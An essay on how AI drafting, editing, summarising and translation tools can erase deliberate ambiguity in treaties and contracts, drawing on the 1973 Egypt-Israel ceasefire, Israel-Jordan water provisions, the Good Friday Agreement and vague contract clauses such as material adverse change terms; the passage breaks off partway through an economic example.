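# When AI Drafting and Translation Tools Should Keep Deliberate Ambiguity

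## What it means for a text to be left open

Open wording leaves a question of meaning or application unsettled. Treaties, contracts, statutes and diplomatic statements contain a great deal of it. Some of it is careless, but much is deliberate, because negotiators could not agree or legislators wanted somebody else to decide later. People now use AI systems to draft, edit, review, summarise and translate such texts, and a system that makes a sentence clearer may settle a question the drafters chose to leave open.

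A ceasefire agreement between Egypt and Israel contains a short example. On 22 October 1973 the UN Security Council called for an end to the war between them. The fighting went on, and Israeli forces surrounded Egypt's Third Army near Suez. A return to the positions of 22 October would have ended the encirclement. On 11 November the two countries signed a six-point agreement brokered by Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State. In its second point they agreed to begin talks at once "to settle the question of the return to the 22 October positions", and to do so "in the framework of agreement on the disengagement and separation of forces".

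Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, understood this as a promise. In a memoir passage reprinted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, he lists "a U.S. pledge of return to the October 22 cease-fire line" among the agreed points. Israel's prime minister disagreed. Two days after the signing, Meir (1973), in *Statement to the Knesset by Prime Minister Golda Meir*, told Israel's parliament that the positions of 22 October were "a concept that never existed and does not exist in reality". The text reasonably allows both interpretations, or readings. "The question of the return" can mean the details of a return that is going to happen, or whether there will be a return at all.

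Suppose an official asks an AI drafting tool for a plainer version of the clause. The tool might naturally write that the parties will begin talks on how and when forces will return to their 22 October positions. This is easier to follow, but it means Israel has conceded the return. If the new version says they will discuss whether forces should return, Egypt loses its pledge. A third version could mention only talks on separating the two armies, omitting the date Sadat had asked for. Even the side that an edit seems to favour would probably lose, because it needed the other's signature on a document that also gave Egypt daily supplies for the town of Suez and gave Israel its prisoners back.

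Even the punctuation could matter. On 8 November, the United States and Israel agreed on their own memorandum about the ceasefire. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1973) includes the text, which has the same clause but puts "the return to 22 Oct 1973 positions" in quotation marks. The telegram doesn't explain why. The obvious guess is that Israel wanted to distance itself from the phrase by marking it as somebody else's words. A copy-editing tool could easily mistake the marks for clutter.

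### Ambiguity, vagueness, generality and silence

Everyday English uses "vague" and "ambiguous" more or less interchangeably. Lawyers and philosophers keep them apart.

A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. Barnett (2013), in *Interpretation and Construction*, gives the example of "arms" in the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which could mean weapons or limbs. He also quotes a test from the contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth: an ambiguous word can be both clearly right and clearly wrong for the same object, as "light" is for dark feathers. Context usually shows which sense the author meant, as it does in the Second Amendment, where "arms" means weapons. The 22 October clause is also ambiguous, but its context supports both sides.

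A term is vague when it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. The Fourth Amendment restricts "searches", and Barnett asks whether police search a house when they measure the heat coming off it with a thermal camera. "Search" has only one sense here, but this act falls between those that are plainly searches and those that plainly are not.

A general term covers many different things without distinguishing among them. British road law once made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres, and the word clearly covered both lorries and buses. Generality is therefore different from vagueness, though a word can be both general and vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes Garner v Burr (1951), in which Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because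 they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was. An editor who replaces "vehicle" with "car, lorry or bus" removes the doubt about chicken coops but also exempts motorcycles.

Silence means that the text does not address a question. McGinnis (2021), in *The Power of Interpretation*, puts such gaps under a separate heading from ambiguity and vagueness. The six-point agreement, for example, does not mention Egypt's blockade of Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Yet according to the State Department, Egypt had orally agreed to ease the blockade, and the American memorandum with Israel stated that the ceasefire ruled a blockade out. The omission from the text that Egypt signed was hardly an oversight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that silence communicates something only when the circumstances give it a meaning.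 A tool that has the six points but none of the side documents cannot tell this gap from a forgotten term, and if it suggested wording to fill the gap, it would put in writing what Egypt had agreed to only orally.

### What a definition can fix

The usual remedy for an unclear word is to define it. For ambiguity this works. Solum (2010), in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, uses the word "cool", which can mean stylish or low in temperature. A definition can specify temperature, and the ambiguity is gone, but nobody can say at what point a warming room stops being cool. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, make the same observation about "harmful". It might refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and after a drafter has chosen emotional harm there are still cases on which sensible people will differ. (They use "ambiguity" as an umbrella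 term for vagueness as well, which needs watching when one sets their work beside legal writing.)

Some definitions remove vagueness by supplying a measure. "Bald" is vague when applied to a tyre, but if the law states a minimum depth of tread, then for legal purposes virtually every tyre is clearly bald or clearly not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Lawmakers often have good reason to avoid a measure, however. A rule against careless driving, unlike a speed limit, has to cover conduct too varied for any number, so it leaves those who apply it to work out what care a driver owes to other people. "Reasonable care" and "satisfactory condition" leave similar judgments to those who apply negligence law and contracts.

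Whether such standards are vague at all is disputed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that they differ from words like "heap" because they call for a judgement of value rather than a boundary. The encyclopedia entry replies that borderline cases remain. If a tyre wears away one molecule at a time, no sound theory of careless driving will identify the molecule whose loss makes the driver careless. On either view, a tool that replaces "satisfactory condition" with "free from visible defects" has changed the obligation.

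How much a tool could settle by reading more depends on whether evidence can resolve vagueness as well as ambiguity. Barnett and Solum both separate interpretation, which is finding out what words mean, from construction, which is giving them legal effect. Evidence about context will resolve most ambiguity, but they argue that the meaning of a vague term leaves some cases open, so somebody has to decide them. No quantity of eighteenth-century documents, for example, will show whether thermal imaging is a search. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, whom Barnett is answering, treat ambiguity and vagueness as essentially one problem, to be resolved by the weight of evidence. If they are right, a tool with enough background could properly settle much more than Barnett would allow.

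One exception concerns ambiguity, and it matters most for negotiated texts. Solum raises the possibility of "irreducible ambiguity", where the context shows that the authors meant a term to be ambiguous, so there is no fact about which sense is correct. Solum gives no example, but the 22 October clause looks like a good candidate. The two sides' statements show how they disagreed, and it is hard to see what further document could establish a shared meaning.

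### Open, intended, desirable

Three questions about such wording are easy to confuse: whether the text is open, whether its authors meant it to be, and whether the openness is good.

Whether a text is open depends on the language and its context. Disagreement among competent readers is evidence of openness but does not prove it. The magistrates and the appeal judges disagreed about the chicken coop, but one of the two courts may have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their disagreement alone does not show that the law had left the point undecided.

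Whether wording was left open on purpose is a historical question, and the record is often incomplete. The State Department found no record of the conversation in Cairo at which Kissinger and Sadat agreed the six points. It reprints both men's memoirs, which conflict. Kissinger writes that he advised Sadat to forgo the 22 October line, arguing that this would speed up an Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal, and that Sadat agreed. Sadat writes that the United States promised the line. Meir told the Israeli parliament that the "generalized text" needed further dialogue on how to carry it out, and that the government had intensively discussed with the Americans what the articles meant in practice before accepting them. Together with the quotation marks in the memorandum, this makes a good circumstantial case that at least the Israelis and the Americans knew the phrase settled nothing. It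 is harder to say what Sadat believed. Some open wording is simply a drafting error, such as a misplaced modifier, though on the page it may look just like a deliberate choice.

Whether an ambiguity is desirable is a separate judgement from whether it was intended. The framers of the US Constitution wrote "other Persons" to avoid the word "slavery", which Barnett counts as deliberate ambiguity. Few people would now defend it. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* argues that deliberately ambiguous terms prolonged and finally doomed the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians. But unplanned openness can turn out well. The drafters of the Fourth Amendment had no view on thermal cameras, yet they chose a word loose enough for the Supreme Court to hold in 2001 that scanning a house with one is a search.

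A tool that correctly detects an open clause has therefore answered only the first question. If it then concludes that the clause needs fixing, it assumes answers to the other two, and the answer about intention often depends on facts that are not in the document.

### Constructive ambiguity and its attribution to Kissinger

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for open wording that negotiators adopt knowingly so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. The wording need not be ambiguous in the strict sense. *Still agreeing to disagree*, an article on UN Security Council resolutions about the use of force, includes redundancies, contradictions and imprecisions under the term.

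James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard, defines it a little differently. The Nixon Foundation's *James Sebenius is co-author of “Kissinger the Negotiator”*, a summary of an interview, gives his definition as agreements that let people go forward in ways they would like but cannot express openly, often for domestic political reasons. On this account, the parties may be closer in private than they can admit. If Kissinger's memory of Cairo is right, Sadat was in roughly that position, willing to drop the 22 October line but better off with a text that still mentioned it.

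Writers usually credit the term "constructive ambiguity" to Kissinger, but the evidence is thinner than the claim's familiarity suggests. The Nixon Foundation states that Kissinger "termed" the method constructive ambiguity, but gives no date and cites no text. Brookings credits him with first using the technique in the 1970s, which doesn't establish who coined the term. *Still agreeing to disagree* says only that it is "generally attributed" to him. According to its Barnes & Noble listing, the book that Sebenius co-wrote has a foreword by Kissinger and uses the phrase, in quotation marks, in a chapter title. That suggests Kissinger did not mind the association, but the book appeared in 2018, more than forty years after the events.

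The phrase was certainly in circulation soon after the Camp David accords of 1978, when Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* used it in its opening lines without explaining it or crediting anyone. The passages from Kissinger's memoirs that the State Department reprints describe the Cairo bargain in detail but do not contain the phrase. People commonly attribute it to Kissinger, but usually without citing a dated use in his own words, which would be needed to say that he coined it.

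### Language models and the tasks at issue

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the user's instructions, the document and whatever it has already written to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, first on an enormous body of writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers, which make helpful-looking text more likely. Many current models also write working notes before the final answer. A model can copy an ambiguous clause as readily as it can rewrite it, but no step in this process lists the clause's readings and checks that they have all survived, unless the instructions or the notes happen to supply one. If the negotiating history is neither in the input nor in what the model learned in training,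 nothing shows that "the question of the return" is deliberate rather than clumsy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model gives a single resolution of a term that has several legitimate readings.

Five tasks bring drafting tools into contact with open wording:

- Drafting from instructions. The user describes a deal and the tool writes the clause. A user who asks for "prompt" notice and receives "within five business days" has a different contract from the one they described.
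- Editing. The text already exists, and the request is to shorten it, put it into plain English or make its terms consistent. Consistency sounds harmless, but two parts of a treaty may use different words because the parties wanted different things in them.
- Contract review, in which the tool reads a draft, often the other side's, then reports problems and proposes changes. Pointing out a vague term leaves the contract as it was. A proposed replacement may reopen a point that the parties had got past by leaving it vague.
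- Summarising. The original stays intact, but busy people act on the summary. "Israel agreed to discuss returning to the 22 October positions" is a fair length for a briefing note, and it already leans towards one reading.
- Translation, where the second language may have no phrase that allows the same two readings, so that the tool has to choose even when its instructions are to change nothing.

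## Why negotiators leave treaty wording open

Treaty negotiators tend to use open wording late in the talks, when they have settled most of the text but still disagree on one point, and neither delegation can concede it without losing support at home. Somebody then finds a phrase that both can sign and each can explain differently to its own parliament. The treaty takes effect with the point unsettled. Afterwards the parties may settle it by practice, as one side acts under the clause and the other comes to accept it. A court or tribunal may choose between the readings, or the parties may negotiate again. Some points stay unsettled for decades. Diplomats have argued since 1967 over how much territory Security Council Resolution 242 required Israel to leave.

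Open wording lets both sides secure the rest of the treaty without publicly backing down, and it can also help them later. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found deliberate ambiguities of both kinds in the water provisions of the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. Some let each government present the treaty differently at home, which defused opposition. Others left room to change the water deliveries in a future crisis without renegotiating the treaty. Such wording probably doesn't persuade the wider public, since ambiguous statements did not win broader support when researchers tested them. But a leader may only need to hold a cabinet or a party together.

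Each side also hopes the clause will later be settled in its favor, but their chances are rarely equal. A government that prefers the status quo can leave the clause unsettled for decades, while one that signed in the hope of change must first get it settled, and by then it has often already made its own concessions.

### Water for Jordan

Israel and Jordan share the Jordan River and its tributary the Yarmouk, and water was the last issue they resolved in their peace talks. *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, by Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, draws partly on interviews with officials to describe how the two countries reached agreement. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its rights to the water. Israel wanted a list of quantities, because water rights depend on geography, past use and need, and there is no agreed formula for weighing these factors. Israel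 also feared that talk of rights would invite new claims on the Jordan River.

In 1993 Israel and Jordan agreed to secure their "rightful water share" and left the meaning of the phrase to be settled later. Near the end of the talks they agreed on "rightful allocation". "Rightful" gave Jordan its reference to rights, and "allocation" tied those rights to the quantities in the treaty, as Israel wanted. A copy-editor might well cut "rightful" as redundant because the treaty lists the quantities anyway, and Jordan would lose the word it had bargained for.

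Jordan claimed water from the Sea of Galilee. Israel denied that Jordan had any standing as a country bordering the lake and insisted on keeping the lake's name out of the treaty, although everybody knew some of the water would come from there. The negotiators wrote that it would come "from the Jordan River directly upstream from Deganya gates", and they deliberately left the meaning of "Jordan River" ambiguous. The gates control the outflow from the lake, so on an ordinary map the water directly upstream of them is the lake. A tool that checked the clause for geographical accuracy would probably correct it.

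The *Israel-Jordan Peace Treaty* (1994) leaves a difficult question about money open. Under Annex II, the two countries "shall cooperate in finding sources" for an additional 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year for Jordan, but the clause specifies neither the source nor who pays. The drafters dealt with other costs quite carefully in the same article. For example, Jordan pays to operate and maintain the summer transfer from the Jordan River, and Israel "will explore the possibility of financing" the running costs of a supply of desalinated water. The drafters are therefore unlikely to have forgotten to specify who would pay for the largest new supply in the annex.

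The negotiators passed the problem to a Joint Water Committee of three members from each country, which had a year to produce a plan for the two governments to decide on. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, citing Fischhendler, explains that the committee allowed the negotiators to leave politically sensitive issues open.

Leaving cost out of the treaty let Israel and Jordan ratify it, according to *What constitutes an equitable water share* (Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues, 2019). The omission then led to what the paper calls a "mini-crisis", as the governments disagreed over where the extra water would come from and who would pay for it. Israel eventually agreed to supply 25 million cubic metres a year for three years, until a desalination plant was ready. More than two decades later, Jordan was still getting that amount. Jordan could reasonably say that it had received half of what the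 treaty promised, while Israel could answer that it had promised to cooperate in looking for the water.

Drought tested another gap in the treaty. The annex gives Israel fixed amounts from the Yarmouk and gives Jordan the rest, so a shortage there falls mainly on Jordan. But Israel also owes Jordan a fixed 20 million cubic metres from the Jordan River each summer, with no rule for reducing it in a dry year. In early 1999, during a severe drought, Israel proposed cutting the supply, and Jordan rejected the idea outright, The Independent reported. Jordanian officials suggested that Israel was trying to escape its treaty obligations. By late April the two governments had resolved the dispute, but they announced no specific figures (JTA 1999). Talozi and colleagues credit the Joint Water Committee with working out temporary terms. The treaty was flexible enough to survive the drought, as the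 negotiators presumably hoped, but only after a public quarrel.

Loose drafting does not explain all the later friction. A separate 2021 agreement between Israel and Jordan lapsed without renewal amid tension over Gaza and the West Bank, even though it set a definite quantity, another 50 million cubic metres a year. The National reported the result in *Israeli water supplies to Jordan drop by half* (2026). Israel still supplies about 50 million cubic metres a year under the 1994 treaty, according to RUSI's *The Resource Politics of Cold Peace*.

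### Weapons in Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 created a government in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The nationalists included Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The IRA still had its weapons, and unionist politicians wanted it to give them up. The negotiators called this "decommissioning", a tactful term for disarmament.

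In the British-Irish Council's text of the *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, all participants reaffirm their commitment to the "total disarmament" of paramilitary groups and undertake to "use any influence they may have" to achieve decommissioning within two years of the referendums on the agreement. In an earlier paragraph, which Alpha History reproduces, they recall that they had already called resolving the decommissioning issue "an indispensable part of the process of negotiation".

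Unionists could point to the words "total" and "indispensable" in the Good Friday Agreement, and to its two-year target for decommissioning. Sinn Féin could reply that it had promised only to use "any influence they may have", and that no sentence made decommissioning a condition of taking office. If an editor shortened that phrase to "their influence", Sinn Féin would be conceding that it had influence over the IRA, which the original wording let it avoid.

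With the question left open, most members of both the Ulster Unionist Party and Sinn Féin campaigned for the Good Friday Agreement. *The Belfast/Good Friday Agreement* (Torrance, Curtis and McCaffrey, 2023) records that 71.1 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland approved it on a turnout of 81 per cent. In the Republic of Ireland, 94 per cent backed the necessary constitutional changes.

The open wording on disarmament soon caused problems. Voters elected the new assembly in June 1998, but unionists would not form a government with Sinn Féin before the IRA disarmed, and Sinn Féin denied that the agreement required this. The British and Irish governments tried to coordinate the two steps in April 1999, and the American mediator George Mitchell tried again that autumn. The institutions started work in December 1999, a delay that Coakley (2010), in *Implementation Issues and the Pursuit of a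 Settlement in Northern Ireland*, attributes mainly to the disarmament dispute. The IRA disarmed between 2001 and 2005, starting after the two-year target had passed. By then the governments had already released the last of the 428 prisoners who qualified under the agreement, a concession that nobody could realistically reverse. The institutions collapsed in October 2002, for more than one reason, and did not return until 2007.

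Coakley's two standards for a durable peace agreement help in judging whether the ambiguity in Northern Ireland's was worthwhile. The stricter standard requires the parties to carry out the central terms in full, which took nine years to come close to happening. The other requires them to carry out enough to prevent a return to war, and by that standard the agreement has done well. Noel Anderson, a University of Toronto political scientist quoted in The Royal Gazette, takes the second view, arguing that the ambiguity "carved out the time and space" for both sides to believe they could pursue their aims without violence. *Constructive Ambiguity and the Peace Process in Northern Ireland* (Dingley, 2005) calls the agreement a surrender to terrorism that increased sectarianism. It was published in the year the IRA finished disarming and two years before power-sharing resumed, so the strongest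 evidence for the other side was still to come. *Cooking the Fudge* (Mitchell, 2009), published after both events, finds that the ambiguity helped political progress but was unhelpful to relations between the two communities.

The disagreement is largely about whether a clear text could have won the same signatures in 1998, which nobody can test. The Sunningdale agreement of 1973 offers a rough comparison. In it, British, Irish and Northern Irish politicians planned a Council of Ireland to link north and south, and the power-sharing government fell within six months. *Understanding aspiration, anxiety, assumption and ambiguity*, a book chapter about that failure, treats ambiguity as one of the causes and questions whether ambiguity deserves the credit for the peace after 1998. But the violence was near its worst in 1973, and paramilitary groups were outside the talks, so wording can explain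 only part of the difference.

Coakley describes the 1998 Good Friday Agreement's declaration on Northern Ireland's constitutional status as "quite explicit". Negotiators could leave the wording on weapons open partly because they had been clear about the issue that frightened people most.

### General wording and new technology

Another defence of open wording is that it helps a treaty survive changes its drafters could not foresee. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) provides the best evidence for this, though it supports a narrower claim than advocates of constructive ambiguity might like. Its theory distinguishes general rules from vague ones. When a new technology appears, governments have to decide whether an old rule covers it. A vague rule lets each government defend the answer it prefers. A general rule leads them towards the same answer, because the new technology is usually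 a type of thing the rule already covers, and denying this looks like bad faith. For example, a ban on vehicles would have covered the first cars, but a ban on horse-drawn carriages would not.

Canfil tested this on 450 advanced law students and lawyers, who entered a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They read an imaginary treaty that limited each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and advised whether a new satellite counted towards the limit. The experiment randomly varied the following:

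- The satellite had either a fairly ordinary orbit or a very unusual one.
- The treaty's definition was either specific or imprecise. One specific version referred to a "planetary barycenter", for instance, where the imprecise version had "gravitational centerpoint".
- The client was either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it.

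With the specific definition, participants readily applied the limit to the ordinary satellite but were reluctant to apply it to the unusual one. The estimated effect was 4.8 points on a seven-point scale. With the imprecise definition, they tended to apply the limit to both. Working for the interested government made no statistically significant difference to their conclusions, even though the prizes rewarded advice the client would accept. It did change their reasoning, as advisers to the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the text, while advisers to the government wrote more about credibility and legitimacy.

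The imprecise treaty contained two general provisions and two vague ones. Canfil intended this as a hard test, reasoning that the vague provisions should have divided participants. That is fair, but because no participant saw a treaty with only one type of wording, the design cannot show how much each type contributed. The experiment also doesn't reproduce constructive ambiguity as diplomats use it. Two governments read "rightful allocation" in opposite ways before they signed, while nobody in the experiment had signed anything. Canfil's own theory is that vague wording invites conflicting interpretations, which is close to what critics of constructive ambiguity say.

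The historical half of the study compares two treaties on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". When American forces used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam, most other governments held that its wording covered them. The United States wanted to join the Protocol, and eventually renounced most battlefield use rather than defend an interpretation few others accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is about 200 pages long and lists chemicals by their structure. Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists, and after a poisoning in England in 2018, the members took more than a year and a half to add them.

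Canfil goes too far in concluding that novichok's omission from the Convention's list kept members from finding Russia in breach. Article II also has a general definition, under which any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for permitted purposes. Using novichok to poison somebody therefore broke the Convention whether or not the chemical was listed. This correction helps the theory, because the general definition covered a new weapon that the detailed list omitted. An editor who replaces a broad word such as "vehicle" with a list likewise risks leaving out new cases. Wording like Sinn Féin's promise needs a separate defence.

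### When postponement makes things worse

Critics answer that an unsettled point can become harder to settle after signature. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, returned to the Israel–Jordan water agreement to study how officials carried it out. In calm conditions, governments can treat clarifying a clause as a question about water, but when politics and rainfall are both unstable, each starts to see it as a test of the wider relationship, and a clarification becomes much harder to reach. Fischhendler found that this change is sudden. A disagreement can pass a threshold and quickly turn into a conflict, though there are early signs that an attentive official could notice. The drought of 1999 fits this description, but one agreement cannot show where the threshold lies in others. A water treaty between Jordan and Syria in the same basin has had similar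 trouble. According to the Jordan Times' *Transboundary water relations in post-conflict Syria*, its ambiguity made the text easier to agree on and harder to implement.

Delay can also consistently favour one side. In the Oslo II agreement of 1995, Israel accepted that Palestinian water rights existed, but the parties left "reasonable and equitable" undefined. According to Fischhendler and colleagues, many Israeli negotiators who opposed recognising those rights had decided to put off clarifying them until the final peace talks and meanwhile divide the water on practical grounds. The final talks never produced an agreement. Palestinian officials later resolved not to repeat what they saw as mistakes in wording, and a draft from the Camp David talks in 2000 contained more explicit terms. Fischhendler and colleagues warn that ambiguous language can protect the status quo, which usually suits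 the stronger party. They suggest that weaker parties train negotiators to exploit ambiguous wording, which is sensible but assumes that the stronger party will resume negotiations.

Wording left open in an old treaty can also allow new disputes. During the 2020 dispute over Brexit, the British government and the European Commission both cited the Good Friday Agreement to support conflicting positions. Whitten (2020), in *The Belfast ‘Good Friday’ Agreement and Unconstructive Ambiguity*, counts the agreement's ambiguity about national identity among its great triumphs, but shows how awkward it became once trade borders were at issue.

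Statistics do not yet show whether constructive ambiguity makes settlements more or less durable. One finding in Coakley's review of research on civil wars is that half of all negotiated settlements broke down within five years. Outside enforcement and a long conflict beforehand are among the factors that seem to help settlements last, but the review does not include how open the wording was. The cases for and against constructive ambiguity therefore rest mostly on individual histories, in which it is hard to tell whether a bad clause or a bad relationship between the parties caused the failure.

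### What an interpreter does with an open clause

If the parties cannot agree on a meaning, lawyers turn to Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. International courts treat these articles as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the Convention.

Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the treaty in good faith and gives its terms their "ordinary meaning" in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, annexes, side agreements among all the parties, and documents by some parties that the others accepted as related to the treaty. For the 1973 ceasefire clause, the quotation marks in the American memorandum with Israel would have counted as context only if Egypt had accepted the memorandum.

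The interpreter also considers the parties' later practice, but only if it shows that they agree on the meaning. Jordan might argue that years of Israeli deliveries confirm a duty to supply the additional water. Israel might reply that it agreed to a temporary arrangement without conceding anything about the clause. A term also has a special meaning if the parties intended one, which would be Jordan's best basis for arguing that "rightful" adds to the clause's meaning.

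Article 32 then allows an interpreter to consider the preparatory work, meaning the drafts, minutes and statements from the negotiations, and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. The interpreter may always use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A clause that negotiators wrote to carry two readings is quite likely to qualify as ambiguous, so the record may decide the case. Experienced negotiators therefore put their own understanding into the minutes and object to the other side's, or they make sure that few minutes exist.

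A state that relies on the negotiating record can still lose. In 1990 Qatar and Bahrain signed minutes about taking a territorial dispute to the International Court of Justice. An early draft would have let either state submit the case. At Bahrain's request the final version referred to "the two parties", which Bahrain took to mean both acting together. Qatar went to the court alone, and in 1995 the judges decided by ten votes to five that it could. They found that the text permitted this and that the fragmentary drafting history did not prove otherwise. Judge Stephen Schwebel, dissenting, thought the history showed that Bahrain had meant to prevent either state from submitting the case alone.

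The Vienna rules have no special instruction for cases where the record plainly shows that the parties agreed to disagree. A tribunal hearing such a case still has to rule, perhaps by finding that the party relying on the clause has not proved an obligation. Parties who want a clause to stay open therefore have reason to keep it away from judges. The question of additional water for Jordan went to a committee with equal numbers from each side and then to the two governments. The decommissioning promise came from political parties, which cannot sue one another before the International Court of Justice.

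The two articles put the signed words first, whoever or whatever suggested them, which makes edits before signature more consequential. If a drafting tool turns an ambiguous clause into a clear one and the delegations miss the change, the ordinary meaning will come from the new wording. Interpreters could then use the minutes, which would show what the negotiators wanted, to confirm that meaning. They could use them to replace it only if it led to an absurd or unreasonable result.

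## Why contracting parties choose vague terms

When companies leave a contract clause open, either side can usually ask a court to decide what it means. Treaty negotiators can often avoid this risk, but companies take it frequently. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, searched a library of 24,965 contracts and found "best efforts" in 17 per cent of them and "reasonable" in 53 per cent. Both terms are vague rather than ambiguous. Most of the economic theory concerns vagueness and doesn't necessarily apply to ambiguity.

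### Paying before signing or after a dispute

The standard explanation compares the costs of a contract before and after signing. Before signing, the parties pay people to foresee what might happen, work out who should do what in each case, bargain over it and write it down. Precise terms need more of this work. After signing, the parties may have to pay for lawyers and evidence in a dispute, and they risk the judge getting it wrong. Vague terms make disputes more likely and more expensive. Scott and Triantis call the costs before and after signing front-end and back-end costs, and argue that parties should mix precise and vague terms to get the most benefit for the total cost.

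Suppose precise wording would cost $10,000 in extra legal work and prevent any dispute, while a dispute over vague wording would cost $200,000. The precise wording is worth paying for only if the chance of a dispute is above 5 per cent. Parties also have to pay during drafting for every contingency they write down, though most will never happen. If they leave the term vague, they pay later only for the contingency that does happen, and may avoid much of that cost by settling.

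A vague term also changes what a court has to do. Scott and Triantis compare a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with one for a widget of merchantable quality. In a dispute over weight, the court decides whose evidence to believe. In a dispute over quality, it must first decide what counts towards quality, perhaps weight, strength or finish, and then hear evidence on each. The parties have in effect left the choice of test to the court, which makes sense if the right test depends on events that nobody can foresee at signing. It makes less sense if the parties know things about their business that a judge will never learn, which is one reason they sometimes fix the damages for a breach in advance.

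Many economists had doubted that parties would use vague terms. Oliver Hart, who later won a Nobel prize for work on incomplete contracts, used his own book as an example. Neither he nor the publisher could have proved in court that it met some standard of quality, so his royalties depended on sales. Scott and Triantis reply that a judge in a civil case only has to decide which side's evidence is stronger, so vague terms cost less to enforce than the theory assumed. Gennaioli and Ponzetto (2015), in *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, find that the best contract is vague even in a model with biased judges and opportunistic litigants. "Best efforts" clauses are common, which counts against Hart's prediction but doesn't show that anybody weighed the costs. Scott and Triantis concede that it is hard to know how far parties consciously plan for litigation.

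On the cost argument, parties should be precise about matters that are likely to arise and vague about remote ones. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai (2015), in *Constructive Ambiguity*, extend this into a distinction between the core of a deal and its periphery, based on how probable, significant and near an event is. (They use "ambiguity" for vague terms, contradictions and gaps.) They add that haggling over remote failures can damage trust, which matters in a long relationship such as a technology licence. Their distinction is not always easy to apply. One drug licence they quote requires the company to launch the product "at the earliest commercially reasonable date". The launch is surely at the core of that deal, which would favour a precise date, but the parties might have had to guess one.

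### Material adverse change clauses

Lawyers spend a great deal of time negotiating the material adverse change (MAC) clause, the best-known vague clause in business law, so saving drafting effort cannot explain its vagueness. When one company agrees to buy another, the sale typically takes two to four months to close, while shareholders and regulators approve it and the seller continues to run the business. A MAC clause lets the buyer walk away if the business suffers a serious decline before closing, but the contract rarely specifies how serious the decline must be.

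*Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) uses as an example Pfizer's 2009 agreement to buy the drug company Wyeth for about $68 billion. The agreement's material adverse change (MAC) clause covers anything "materially adverse to the financial condition, assets, liabilities, business or results of operations" of Wyeth. Other clauses set exact limits, such as one barring Wyeth from buying stakes in other businesses for more than $50 million each or $200 million in total. The drafters could easily have added a threshold for earnings or share price to the MAC clause too. An AI tool that added one would be changing a term that experienced lawyers had left vague.

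Material adverse change (MAC) clauses are only partly vague. Most have exceptions for changes in the general economy, the industry or the law, unless these changes harm the seller disproportionately. The exceptions remove risks that the seller cannot control, so the clause mainly covers problems in the seller's own business.

Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many of these contracts, have interpreted the clauses narrowly. In 2001 the meat company IBP reported a 64 per cent year-on-year fall in quarterly earnings, but the court still made Tyson Foods complete its purchase because a short-term fall was not enough. No Delaware court found a material adverse change until 2018, when one released the German company Fresenius from its $4.75 billion contract to buy the drug maker Akorn (Hwang 2022, *Collaborative Intent*). A clause can also affect a deal without a court ruling. In 2007 the investment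 firm Lone Star invoked one against the mortgage lender Accredited Home Lenders, and the two settled on $295 million instead of about $400 million.

### How expensive litigation can help

Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of going to court can be an advantage. In their example, a buyer agrees to acquire a company that may suffer a setback before closing, such as the loss of important customers. Without the setback, the company is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller. With the setback, it is worth $50 million to the buyer and $40 million to the seller.

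The seller can prevent the setback by spending $40 million on customer relations, staff morale and other things that are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, the setback is certain. The spending is worthwhile overall because it makes the company worth $50 million more to the buyer. Both sides can see whether the setback has happened, and the seller has all the bargaining power. The contract has to give the seller a reason to spend the money.

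Under an unconditional contract, the buyer must complete the purchase whatever happens. The seller receives the agreed price either way, so it keeps the $40 million. The buyer foresees this and will pay only $50 million.

Under a precise contract, the buyer may leave if some easily checked figure, such as reported earnings, falls below a threshold. The figure is right 75 per cent of the time. If the seller spends nothing, there is a 75 per cent chance that the figure reveals the setback and the two sides renegotiate the price to $50 million. There is a 25 per cent chance that the figure misses the setback and the seller collects the full price. The seller will therefore spend the money only if the price P satisfies:

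P − 40 ≥ (0.75 × 50) + (0.25 × P)

This requires a price of at least $103.33 million, which is more than the company is ever worth to the buyer. (The article reverses the inequality, but its threshold is correct.) The seller again spends nothing, and the buyer again pays $50 million.

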